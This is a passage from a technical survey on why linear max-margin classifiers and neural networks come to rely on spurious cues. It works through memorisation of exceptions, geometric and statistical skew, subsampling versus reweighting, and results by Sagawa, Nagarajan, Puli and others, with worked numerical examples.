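For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimate is 0.24 with 100 examples and 0.07 with 1,000. Both figures are too low because the approximation overstates the expected maximum. For 500 standard normal draws, it gives 3.53, while the true value is 3.04. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, therefore recommend dropping the approximation unless n is enormous.

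*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists a more exact expected maximum of 2.51 for 100 draws, which puts the expected single-feature margin at 0.37. Grossmann (2022) calculates 3.24 for 1,000 draws in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, which gives a margin of 0.19. He also finds that 95% of 1,000-draw samples have a maximum between 2.68 and 4.05, which would put the margin between 0.33 and −0.01. The feature therefore fails to separate the classes in a few samples of this size.

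Suppose the cue also has a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 0.05. Its margin hardly changes as the sample grows, so its advantage over the invariant feature increases. The rule overestimates this increase because the lowest values of the two features seldom occur in the same example. To allow for this, the last column of the table uses the direction whose smallest margin is largest on average. The maximum-margin directions for individual training sets will vary around that direction.

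| Training examples | Invariant margin | Cue margin | Weight ratio from the rule | Weight ratio allowing for rare coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 22 | 3.8 |

So collecting more data of the same kind can increase reliance on the cue, though at a moderate pace. The new examples make the invariant feature look harder to use, and as long as the cue has no exceptions, they provide no evidence against it.

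Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 theorem about classifiers that rely on a cue contains the same logarithm. One of its conditions is that the cue's variance around its means of ±1 is at most 1/(16 ln(100n)), where n is the number of training examples on which the cue agrees with the label. This allows a standard deviation of 0.074 for 1,000 examples and 0.058 for a million. With at least 99% probability, the label times the cue then stays above about 0.65 on all n examples, so a moderate weight on the cue is enough for all of them.

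Nagarajan and colleagues found a matching pattern in real images. They trained max-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using many random features computed from each image and no added cue. The norm of the weights rose as they added training images, which means the largest achievable margin fell. They found the same with CIFAR-10. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder images.

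## When the cue has exceptions: the cost of memorising them

In the two-feature example, the cue points to the right class in every training image. Most real cues have exceptions. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. Each exception adds a margin requirement that becomes harder to meet as the cue's weight grows. A few exceptions can remove the cue from a max-margin classifier, but only if the classifier can't fit them another way with a smaller weight norm.

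### A single exception

Suppose one new training example has a label times invariant feature of 0.2 and a label times cue of −1.1. Together with the hardest ordinary example, it sets two requirements:

0.2 × invariant weight + 0.9 × cue weight ≥ 1

0.2 × invariant weight − 1.1 × cue weight ≥ 1

The second requirement forces the invariant weight above 5 if the cue weight is positive, and the first does so if it is negative. The smallest weights that meet both requirements are therefore 5 for the invariant feature and 0 for the cue, with a squared norm of 25, and the classifier gets every example in a flipped test right. A single exception has this effect however many ordinary examples there are, because the solution depends only on the hardest examples.

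An easier exception, at (1, −1), has a smaller effect. The second requirement becomes invariant weight − cue weight ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are about 1.73 for the invariant feature and 0.73 for the cue, with a squared norm of 3.5. The error on a flipped test falls from 100% to about 14%. The remaining errors are on examples whose invariant feature is below roughly 0.4.

### Fitting the exception through its noise

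A photograph also contains details that have nothing to do with either class, such as a speck of dust or the position of a branch. We represent these details by giving the exception at (0.2, −1.1) a third feature, a noise coordinate of length 1 that is zero in every other example. A weight on this coordinate raises the exception's margin without changing any other. Fitting a training example this way is memorisation, and it does not help on new examples.

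With the original weights of 0.235 and 1.059, the exception has a margin of −1.12. A noise weight of 2.12 raises the margin to 1 and adds 4.5 to the squared norm, for a total of about 5.7. Dropping the cue instead gives a squared norm of 25. The solution with the smallest squared norm, 4.95, adjusts all three weights, to 0.99 for the invariant feature, 0.89 for the cue and 1.78 for the noise. Its error on a flipped test is 44%, compared with zero when the exception had no noise coordinate.

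If there are several exceptions at the same point, each needs its own noise weight:

| Exceptions | Invariant weight | Cue weight | Squared norm | Error on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.9 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 7.7 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 12.7 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.35 | 0.37 | 16.7 | 0% |

Halving the length of the noise doubles the noise weight that each exception needs, which has the same effect as quadrupling the number of exceptions.

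Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar contrast in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, with a cue that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. Without example-specific noise, the classifier learned the cue first and then shifted to the invariant feature to fit the exceptions. When the noise was present, the classifier used it to fit the exceptions and failed on new exceptions. They also made the cue five times larger in scale, so part of its advantage was that it needed only a small weight.

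The table favours the invariant feature in one respect, because only the exceptions have noise coordinates. If every example has a noise coordinate, the classifier can also drop the cue and memorise the ordinary examples whose invariant feature is weak. With one exception, dropping the cue then costs about 6.6 with 100 ordinary examples, 13.4 with 1,000 and 19.7 with 10,000. This cost therefore rises with the size of the dataset, while the cost of keeping the cue rises with the number of exceptions. The cost of dropping the cue cannot exceed 25 here, but only because the invariant feature separates the classes by itself.

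### A model in which every example has noise

Sagawa and colleagues analysed that case in 2020. Their model has three kinds of feature:

- an invariant feature, equal to the label plus Gaussian noise
- a cue, equal to ±1 plus Gaussian noise, where the sign matches the label except in the exceptions
- N noise features, each with variance L²/N, so that every example's noise vector has a length close to L

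When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so each acts much like a coordinate that only one example uses. Sagawa and colleagues define the spurious-core information ratio as the within-class variance of the invariant feature divided by that of the cue. A high ratio means the cue is less noisy than the invariant feature.

The noise weights of a max-margin classifier are a sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. They define an example as memorised if the size of its coefficient is at least γ²/L², for a chosen constant γ. Since the noise vector has squared length L², a coefficient of that size changes the example's own margin by at least about γ². The main proof sets γ² to 0.9, so a memorised example typically gets most of its required margin of 1 from noise.

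Their theorem says that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability, under these conditions:

- exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 training examples, and there are at least 100 of them
- the invariant feature has a within-class variance of at least 1
- the cue's variance is within the limit given in the last section, 1/(16 ln(100n)) for n ordinary examples
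- L² is at most n/360,000
- N is large enough

These conditions are extreme. The first requires at least 200,000 ordinary examples and a majority share of 99.95%. At that size, the cue's variance can be at most 0.0037, so the information ratio is at least 269. The proof also assumes that the overlap between any two noise vectors is at most L²/n⁶, where n here is the total number of examples. A typical overlap is about L²/√N, so N would have to exceed roughly n¹².

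For comparison, the theorem also covers a small model with no noise features, trained with reweighting on unlimited data. One example in 2,001 is an exception, the invariant feature has a variance of 1, and the cue has no noise. This model cannot memorise anything, and its worst-group error is below one quarter.

### Two bounds on the norm

The core of the argument is a comparison between two ways of fitting the training set.

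The first uses the cue and ignores the invariant feature. In all ordinary examples, the label times the cue stays above 0.8, so a cue weight of 1.31 is enough for them. In the exceptions, this weight can lower the margin to about −1.6, and memorisation has to add about 2.6. The squared norm is then at most about

1.7 + 6.8 × number of exceptions ÷ L²

The second way uses the invariant feature and ignores the cue. If the invariant feature has a variance of 1, it points to the wrong class in 16% of all examples. No positive weight on it can fix these, so the classifier has to memorise them. With the proof's constants, the squared norm is at least about

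0.13 × number of all training examples ÷ L²

For the smallest dataset the theorem allows, with L² at its upper limit, the first solution has a squared norm of about 1,200 and the second at least 45,000.

A classifier can also combine the two features, which this comparison ignores, so the full proof starts from the true minimum. Its norm cannot exceed that of the cue-only solution, so it can memorise at most 0.5% of the ordinary examples. The two features alone must give almost all the others a positive margin. This requires the average margin from the two features to be about 2.5 times its standard deviation. The invariant feature can supply at most 1 of the 2.5, because its noise is at least as large as its mean, so the cue must supply at least 1.5. In the exceptions the cue's contribution changes sign, so the average margin is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 standard deviations, and at least two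 thirds of new exceptions are misclassified.

### Between one exception in 2,001 and an even split

The theorem covers only very rare exceptions, but a simplified version of the model shows what happens when exceptions are more common. It assumes that the invariant feature has a variance of 1, the cue has no noise, the noise vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and there are many training examples. If the two features give an example a margin below 1, memorisation has to make up the shortfall, which adds the square of the shortfall to the squared norm. The weights on the two features add almost nothing by comparison. The table gives the smallest squared norm per training example under these assumptions.

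| Share of exceptions | Cue alone | Invariant feature alone | Both | Error on new exceptions, using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.04 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 58% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 16% |

A classifier that uses only the cue needs a smaller weight norm than one that uses only the invariant feature until exceptions reach about 13%. Above that share, the max-margin classifier still gives the cue some weight until exceptions reach 50%. The 16% error in the last row comes from noise in the invariant feature, and no classifier that uses only this feature can do better.

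### What the simulations found

Sagawa and colleagues' main simulation had 3,000 training examples, 90% of them ordinary. Each example had 100 invariant features with variance 100 and 100 cue features with variance 1. Averaging each set of 100 gives one invariant feature with variance 1 and one cue with variance 0.01, a setup close to the 10% row above.

They trained logistic regression with reweighting on random features, which are random combinations of the inputs with negative values set to zero. More random features make a larger model, which can fit more of the training set exactly. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training examples. As the models grew, the error rose and levelled off at about 55%, near the 58% calculated above. These models had at most about 10,000 random features, so the effect occurs with far fewer than the n¹² noise features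 used in the proof.

The large models had zero training error in every group and did badly only on new exceptions, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions in the training set. In a further test that supports this reading, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise centred on zero. Increasing model size then stopped being harmful, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

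They then varied the two quantities that the theory identifies:

- **Majority share.** A higher share of ordinary examples made large models worse relative to small ones. At 50%, large models did better than every small model.
- **Information ratio.** They changed the cue's variance and kept the invariant feature's at 100. Small models beat large ones only at ratios of 1 or more. The ratio hardly affected the small models, whereas a higher majority share hurt them as well.

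The pattern was similar on image data. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit the whole training set had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and every model with zero training error had at least 42.4%.

All these comparisons use reweighting. Without it, worst-group error at every model size was above 48% in the simulation, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. A small model trained without reweighting uses the cue because that lowers its average loss. Extra capacity therefore raises worst-group error by cancelling the benefit of reweighting.

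### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

Zero training error combined with high test error on the same group is indirect evidence of memorisation. Bayat and colleagues measured it more directly on Waterbirds, scoring each training image by how much the predicted probability of its correct label drops when that image is left out of training. They approximated this score because retraining the network once per image would take too much compute. Exceptions such as waterbirds on land had higher scores than waterbirds on water, as one would expect if the network fits the exceptions individually.

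*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the network this memorisation happens. The researchers zeroed up to three channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points on the exceptions, compared with about 2 points on the ordinary groups. Test accuracy on the exceptions stayed fairly stable, which fits the idea that these channels store details of particular training images.

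This is weaker evidence for the norm argument than it may appear. Before the change, the network correctly classified only 48% of the training set's landbirds on water and 70% of its waterbirds on land. It had not fitted the exceptions, so it was far from the max-margin limit the theory describes. Accuracy on a poorly fitted group may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, since more of the group's examples lie close to the decision boundary.

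### Why deleting examples works better than reweighting them

Reweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but deleting examples can change it. Subsampling deletes randomly chosen examples until all groups are as small as the smallest. The exceptions all remain, so a classifier that uses the cue needs as large a weight norm as before. A classifier that ignores the cue needs a much smaller norm than before, because far fewer ordinary examples with a weak or misleading invariant feature are left to memorise. In the table above, subsampling moves the data from the 10% row to the 50% row.

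On CelebA, subsampling to the size of the smallest group leaves 3.4% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues compared the results with those of the best reweighted model:

| Training method on CelebA | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all images, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large network, subsampled images | 11.1% | 15.1% |

With subsampling, larger networks did better on both measures. Their average error was still higher than the 4.6% of a large network trained on all the images without reweighting.

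Memorisation may not be the only reason subsampling helps. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation based on extreme values that works even with two features and no noise coordinates. With Gaussian spreads, larger groups have more extreme examples. If exceptions are rare enough, the hardest of them can therefore lie further from the boundary than the hardest ordinary examples, even though the cue counts against them. The exceptions then place no limit on the cue's weight, much as the exception at (1, −1) restricted it less than the one at (0.2, −1.1). Deleting ordinary examples makes the groups' extremes similar again.

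Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, when the spreads are uniform, the max-margin classifier approaches the invariant feature as all groups grow, without subsampling. The two-feature example also has uniform spreads, and a large enough sample of exceptions would include one close to (0.2, −1.1). A classifier that cannot memorise that exception would drop the cue.

To check that their account could apply to real images, they reduced the last-layer features of a trained network to the four directions with the most variance. Subsampling still raised worst-group accuracy, from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Four features leave little room for memorising thousands of images, so something else must contribute to the gain. That is not necessarily extreme values, because the baseline was ordinary training without reweighting, which favours the cue even in small models.

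The advantage of subsampling over reweighting also depends on separable data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining a network's last layer on new data that it often cannot separate. They analysed rare classes, not exceptions to a cue, and derived the best weighting factor for a squared loss. When the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual factor, which is the ratio of the class sizes, is 4, but the best factor is 7. Reweighting with the best factor gave a lower worst-class error than subsampling, which discards data that a model of this size can still use.

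### The objection that the invariant feature is noisy

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the invariant feature is often wrong, so even the most accurate classifier for the training distribution would use the cue. This leaves the model open to the objection from Nagarajan and colleagues described in the first section.

The objection applies strongly to the simulation. In the averaged features, the invariant feature has a variance of 1, and the cue is right 90% of the time and has almost no noise. The best possible predictor follows the cue unless the invariant feature points the other way with a value above 1.1. Its average error is 7%, compared with 16% for the invariant feature alone. On the exceptions, it is wrong 54% of the time, almost exactly the error of the large models. If exceptions were as rare as the theorem requires, the best predictor would be wrong on more than 99% of them.

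A high worst-group error in this model therefore does not by itself show that the norm preference made training reach a worse solution. The difference between small and large models under reweighting is stronger evidence. Reweighting makes the cue uninformative on average, so the best predictor for the reweighted data uses only the invariant feature and has an error of 16% in every group. The small models moved towards that solution, but the large ones did not, because they could use noise to fit the exceptions.

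Sagawa and colleagues assume that the invariant feature is noisier, but acknowledge that this need not hold. They suggest that a classifier based on the invariant features might be highly accurate but need a large norm, in which case training could still favour the cue. The exception at (0.2, −1.1) shows this on a small scale. The invariant feature predicts the label correctly in every example, but memorising the exception takes a fifth of the squared norm needed to drop the cue.

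## A perfect invariant feature can still lose

Nagarajan and colleagues start from a dataset in which nobody can blame a noisy invariant feature. The invariant feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The cue is +B or −B, and its sign matches the label in a share p of the training examples. This gives four points: cows and camels, each on the usual and on the unusual background. The max-margin problem has two requirements:

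invariant weight + B × cue weight ≥ 1

invariant weight − B × cue weight ≥ 1

The smallest weights that meet both conditions are 1 for the invariant feature and 0 for the cue. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the cue, whether exceptions make up half the data or one example in a million. Yet trained classifiers use such cues, even in tasks like Waterbirds where the invariant feature determines the label.

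### What makes a task easy

To find what the four points leave out, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of tasks that excludes the complications earlier theories relied on. An "easy" task meets five constraints:

- The invariant features determine the label in every distribution the classifier may meet.
- The distribution of the invariant features is the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the cue is independent of the invariant features.
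- The cue is a single number that takes only two values in training.
- The classifier receives the cue and the invariant features as separate inputs.

Dropping any one of these constraints adds another possible cause of failure. Three have come up already: a noisy invariant feature, a cue that cancels the variation in the invariant feature, and many weak cues that add up to a strong one. Without the second constraint, test animals could be harder to recognise than training animals, which would lower accuracy regardless of how the classifier uses the background.

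The fifth constraint excludes inputs that mix the two features. Suppose the invariant feature is ±1, the cue is ±0.5, and the classifier sees the invariant feature and the sum of the two. The label times the sum is 0.5 or 1.5, so the sum separates the classes even if the cue is random. The single-feature-margin rule gives a weight of 0.8 to the invariant feature and 0.4 to the sum. The classifier will misclassify any later input for which the label times the cue is below −3.

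A residual network failed in a similar way on CIFAR-10. The researchers added a line to the last colour channel of every image, whatever its class. Making the line brighter at test time reduced accuracy by at least 27%. When the channel held only the line, without the original picture, making the line brighter did not reduce accuracy.

### Geometric skew: the exceptions are easier to fit

In the four-point dataset, the invariant feature is equally strong in every example. Real invariant features vary in strength, and the experiments with handwritten digits showed that a classifier needs a larger weight norm to fit a larger training set. A classifier that uses only the invariant features therefore needs a smaller norm to fit a small group of exceptions than to fit the full training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. It lets a classifier keep its norm small by using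 the cue for the ordinary examples and giving the invariant features only enough weight to classify the exceptions correctly.

The two-feature example shows how a perfect invariant feature can still lose if we fix the label times the cue at 1 in ordinary examples and −1 in exceptions. The hardest ordinary example still has an invariant value of 0.2, so the invariant feature alone needs a weight of 5 to reach a margin of 1. The table lists the max-margin weights for different invariant values of the hardest exception.

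| Invariant value of the hardest exception | Norm for exceptions ÷ norm for all examples | Invariant weight | Cue weight | Error on a flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.86 | 0.43 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 13% |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 38% |

If the exceptions are as hard as the ordinary examples, the cue gets no weight, just as with the four points. The easier the exceptions are, the more weight moves to the cue. This explanation is close to Chaudhuri and colleagues' extreme-value account of subsampling, but it measures difficulty by the norm of a whole weight vector, so it also applies to thousands of features.

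For easy tasks with B = 1, the theorem bounds the cue's weight in terms of the ratio r in the second column. Leaving out small correction terms, it reads:

1 − 2√r ≤ cue weight ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is close to 0, the cue's weight is at least about 1. The ordinary examples then have margins of about 1, and reversing the cue lowers those margins by about 2. When r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the cue's weight towards 0.

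The proof of the lower bound compares two norms. A classifier that combines the cue with the invariant weights needed for the exceptions has a norm of at most √(1 + 4m²), where m is the norm of those invariant weights. If the cue's weight c is below 1, the invariant features must provide a margin of at least 1 − c on every training example, which requires a norm of at least (1 − c)M, where M is the norm needed for all examples. The max-margin classifier's norm is also at most √(1 + 4m²), so c cannot be small when M is much larger than m.

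These bounds are loose. In the third row of the table, they are about 0.1 and 4, while the true weight is 0.67. The inequality inside the proof gives a tighter lower bound of 0.55.

A positive weight on the cue also does not guarantee errors, as the second row shows. Puli and colleagues raise this as a criticism and give their own example, a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 200 features. It gave the cue a positive weight but still classified every example in a flipped test correctly.

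### Geometric skew in images and survey data

For their main test, Nagarajan and colleagues took the handwritten-digit task described earlier, with 50,000 random features per image, and added a cue of ±100, about a tenth of the length of the feature vector. They tested the max-margin classifiers on data where the cue was always wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the cue's agreement with the label in training rose from 50% to 100%. An experiment with two classes of CIFAR-10 gave a similar result.

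The experiments also included residual networks. In one, on CIFAR-10, each of the ten classes had its own pattern of coloured lines, which appeared in half of that class's training images. The other half had another class's pattern. Changing the relation between pattern and class at test time lowered accuracy by at least 10%.

A test with cats and dogs had no visible spurious cue, because an image's tint did not depend on the animal. All but about 20 of the 18,000 training images were bluish, and the rest were greenish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. The difference between the blue and green channels explains the drop. In a bluish image, this difference is a copy of the picture at 90% of its original strength, and in a greenish image it is the same copy with the sign reversed. A detector that works on the copy gets bluish images right but tends to get greenish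 ones wrong, so its output is itself a spurious cue. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

In survey data on obesity, a linear classifier could normally predict two broad weight categories perfectly. The researchers selected training examples so that use of public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. The max-margin classifier then scored 99.5% on test cases where the cue agreed with the label and 57.2% where it did not. The cue's share of the weight norm had risen from 0.008 to a still modest 0.12, so a cue can greatly reduce accuracy without dominating the weights.

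The theorem assumes that the norm grows. The evidence for this growth is less direct for neural networks, which have no equally simple measure of margin. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their initial values. This distance grew with the size of the training set under stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, but levelled off under Adam with a shrinking step size.

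### Statistical skew: training stops before the cue has faded

The four points have no geometric skew, but training on them with gradient descent still gives the cue some weight. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of the label times the features. That average is 1 for the invariant feature and (2p − 1) × B for the cue. With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the cue's weight grows 80% as fast as the invariant feature's. The examples where the cue disagrees with the label soon slow this growth, but by then the gradients are small and the weights approach the max-margin direction slowly, so the cue keeps some weight for a long time. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew because it depends on how often the cue agrees with the label.

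For B = 1 and the exponential loss, they solve the training path exactly. Starting from zero and with very small steps,

invariant weight + cue weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

invariant weight − cue weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

where t is the training time. The table gives the cue's weight divided by the invariant feature's, calculated from these formulas.

| Training time | p = 60% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
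| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cue loses influence during training only because the invariant weight outgrows it; the cue's own weight never falls. At p = 90%, the cue's weight is 1.08 at time 100 and levels off at 1.10, while the invariant weight grows from 4.1 to 8.7 to 17.9.

The general theorem covers any easy task in which the invariant features have the same distribution among ordinary examples and exceptions. For late training times, it bounds the cue's contribution to the score divided by that of the invariant features. Up to constant factors, and in simplified form, the bounds are:

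- lower bound: ln[(1 + p) ÷ (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] ÷ ln t
- upper bound: ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ ln t

Both are zero when p is one half and rise with p. The general bound of 1/log t on the distance from the max-margin direction does not depend on the cue in this way, so it cannot explain why stronger cues take longer to fade.

On the four points with B = 1, statistical skew causes no errors in an ordinary flipped test, because the invariant weight exceeds the cue's throughout training. At p = 90% and time 10,000, the cue would have to be reversed and about eight times its training size to cause an error. The proof also shows that the cue's contribution is at most half of ln(p/(1 − p)) for any B. For p = 90% this limit is 1.1, so once the invariant feature contributes more than that to every example, reversing the cue changes no prediction. Statistical skew is therefore most dangerous early in training,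 for examples with weak invariant features, or when the cue becomes more extreme than it was in training.

To test the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data without geometric skew. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with the cue agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing, and used these 60,000 images as the control set. For the comparison set, they added duplicates of the images with a matching cue until those outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates add no constraints to the max-margin problem, so any difference between networks trained on the two sets must come from the path of training. The network trained on the larger set was more vulnerable to changes in the cue's size and its relation to the label.

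A CIFAR-10 version gave the same result, with 50,000 images in the control set and 455,000 in the other. Both sets came from only 5,000 distinct pictures, so accuracy was low. Even the network trained on the control set, which had neither kind of skew, was not fully robust to changes in the cue. The researchers suspect a further cause specific to the way neural networks learn features.

The two skews need different remedies. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay against statistical skew, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. Showing the exceptions more often would also work, since it makes p effectively one half. Neither helps against geometric skew, where the max-margin solution itself uses the cue. For geometric skew, they propose shrinking the margins of the exceptions by a constant factor in the max-margin problem. This makes the exceptions artificially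 harder to fit, but it requires knowing which examples they are.

### A large cue and many noise dimensions

Puli and colleagues wanted a stronger conclusion than a positive weight. They looked for conditions under which the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on a perfect invariant feature. Each example in their model has d features:

- a cue equal to B or −B, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples
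- an invariant feature equal to the label
- d − 2 noise features, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution

Without the noise features, this is the four-point dataset. With them, the classifier can memorise the exceptions. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of exceptions. Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that B × cue weight exceeds the invariant weight, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), when

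- n is greater than N₀
- k is less than n/10
- d is at least C₁ × k × log(3n)
- B is greater than C₂ × √(d/k)

New exceptions then have a negative average margin, because the cue favors the wrong label and outweighs the invariant feature. The noise on a new example is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so accuracy on these exceptions is at most 50%.

The proof builds a classifier that uses only the cue and the noise. Its noise weights are a small factor times the sum of the k exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. For an exception, the dot product of its noise vector with itself is about d, and its products with the other, unrelated vectors in the sum add up to something of order √(kd), positive or negative. An ordinary example gets only the second kind of term, because its noise vector is not in the sum. With k fixed, the first term grows like d and the second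 like √d. When d is large enough, a factor of about 2/d therefore lifts every exception above the required margin and barely changes the scores of ordinary examples.

This classifier has a squared norm of about 4k/d from the noise weights plus 1/B² from the cue. The condition on B keeps the total below about 6k/d. Puli and colleagues show that any classifier that depends at least as much on the invariant feature has a squared norm of at least about 6.7k/d. The max-margin classifier must therefore depend more on the cue.

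### Fewer parameters than examples

The condition on d depends on the number of exceptions, not the size of the training set, because the cue already classifies the other examples correctly and only the exceptions have to be memorised. If exceptions are rare enough, a model with fewer weights than training examples (d < n) can still prefer the cue. Puli and colleagues state this as a corollary. It matters because Sagawa and colleagues had tied memorisation to models large enough to fit every example through noise.

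However, the proven range is far from practice. The gap between 6 and 6.7 is so narrow that the disturbance from noise must be almost zero, which makes C₁ about 5.6 million. With one exception, keeping d below n then requires more than 100 million training examples.

Their experiment was far smaller. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with d = 300 and B = 10, and tested it on data where the cue was right in only 10% of cases. Training accuracy reached 100% and the training loss fell to around 10⁻⁹, but accuracy on this test was below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. The model classified about 90% of new ordinary examples correctly, but only about 30% of new exceptions, so it must have fitted the training exceptions through their noise. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100 also stayed below 40% on the test after 40,000 epochs.

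With about 100 exceptions, the theorem would require more than four billion features, so it does not cover this run. But it is possible to estimate the max-margin classifier for data of this size directly. The invariant feature adds the same amount to every margin, so the question is how large a smallest margin the cue and the noise can reach without it. A standard approximation for Gaussian data in many dimensions gives the following results for 1,000 examples, 100 exceptions and B = 10:

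| Number of features d | Cue contribution ÷ invariant contribution | Accuracy on the flipped test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 300 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 800 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 40% |

The cue overtakes the invariant feature once there are roughly 750 features. This supports the corollary at realistic sizes, since 750 is fewer than the number of examples. It also means the max-margin classifier would have passed the flipped test at d = 300, where the trained model failed.

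That run therefore probably doesn't show the max-margin limit. From about 260 features, the cue and the noise can separate the training set without the invariant feature, so at 300 a training procedure can reach zero training error without it, although this requires a much larger norm. Training may have stayed near such a solution because convergence to the max-margin one is slow. The very low loss suggests that the choice of optimiser may also be a reason. Under plain gradient descent the loss falls like 1/t, so reaching 10⁻⁹ in 50,000 epochs would take unusually large steps. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam lowers the loss much faster and can favour a different norm, as a later section explains.

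### What depends on scale and what on geometry

In the model of Puli and colleagues, the invariant feature on its own has no geometric skew, because fitting the exceptions and fitting the whole training set both require a weight of exactly 1. The skew appears when the classifier can also use noise. At d = 800, fitting the 100 exceptions with the invariant feature and the noise takes a norm of about 0.35, while fitting all 1,000 examples takes about 0.96. Nagarajan and colleagues count every input except the cue as invariant, so their norms include any fitting that happens through noise. Their theorem therefore does not distinguish a classifier that needs less of the invariant feature from one that memorises.

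Scale matters more in the result of Puli and colleagues, because the invariant feature needs a weight of only 1 and relying on the cue has to require less weight than that. Lowering B from 10 to 1 in the d = 800 calculation, with the same noise and exceptions, reduces the cue's contribution from 1.1 to 0.4 times the invariant feature's and raises accuracy on the flipped test from 52% to 91%.

In Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis, the cue can be small if the invariant features are hard enough to use, because only the product of B and the norm that those features need on the full training set has to be large. In the adapted two-feature example, the cue has a scale of 1 and the invariant feature needs a weight of 5, and the cue still gets substantial weight when the exceptions are easy. Real data may well combine a large cue with invariant features that are hard to use. In the digit experiment,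 the cue was a single feature with a value of 100, alongside 50,000 features that together were only ten times as long.

### The disagreement with Ahuja and colleagues

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also studied linear classification with a perfect invariant feature. According to Puli and colleagues, Ahuja's group concluded that ordinary training learns only the invariant feature. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise dimensions.

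Ahuja and colleagues use the four-point dataset, where a classifier has zero training error whenever its weight on the invariant feature exceeds the absolute value of its weight on the cue. They note that gradient descent eventually selects the classifier with no weight on the cue, though "frustratingly" slowly. This dataset is the model of Puli and colleagues with d = 2, so adding noise dimensions is the only change needed to reverse the result. Training examples that contradict the cue rule it out only when the classifier cannot memorise them and must fit them through the invariant feature.

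The description goes too far as a summary of Ahuja and colleagues' whole paper. They say that a max-margin classifier solves this example but not the problem in general. They also prove that ordinary training fails when the cue can take values at test time that it never took in training. In their experiments with the cows and camels unit test, ordinary training had an error of 42% with data from three environments, compared with zero for a model trained on data with scrambled cues.

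The remaining difference is the amount of data. Their theorem guarantees success if every combination of feature values in the test data can also occur in training, and a flipped test meets that condition. But the theorem applies to classifiers that minimise the error over the entire training distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data. Their general model allows any number of features that do not determine the label, so it can include noise dimensions. With unlimited data those dimensions are harmless, because no fixed set of weights can memorise an endless supply of exceptions. Puli and colleagues study a finite sample, where the number of exceptions is limited and the classifier can use the noise in each one to fit it.

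## What a penalty of real strength does

A vanishing penalty only chooses among classifiers that already fit the training set. A larger penalty also worsens the fit, because smaller weights mean smaller margins. Every example then affects the balance between fit and norm, so the averages and variances of the features matter as well as their worst values. A stronger penalty can raise or lower the cue's share of the score, and a short formula shows which.

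### The ridge formula

The calculation is simplest with a squared loss. Ridge regression minimises the average of (1 − margin)² plus λ times the squared norm of the weights. Suppose the two classes mirror each other, the features are independent within each class, and the data are unlimited. The class mean of a feature is then the average of the label times that feature.

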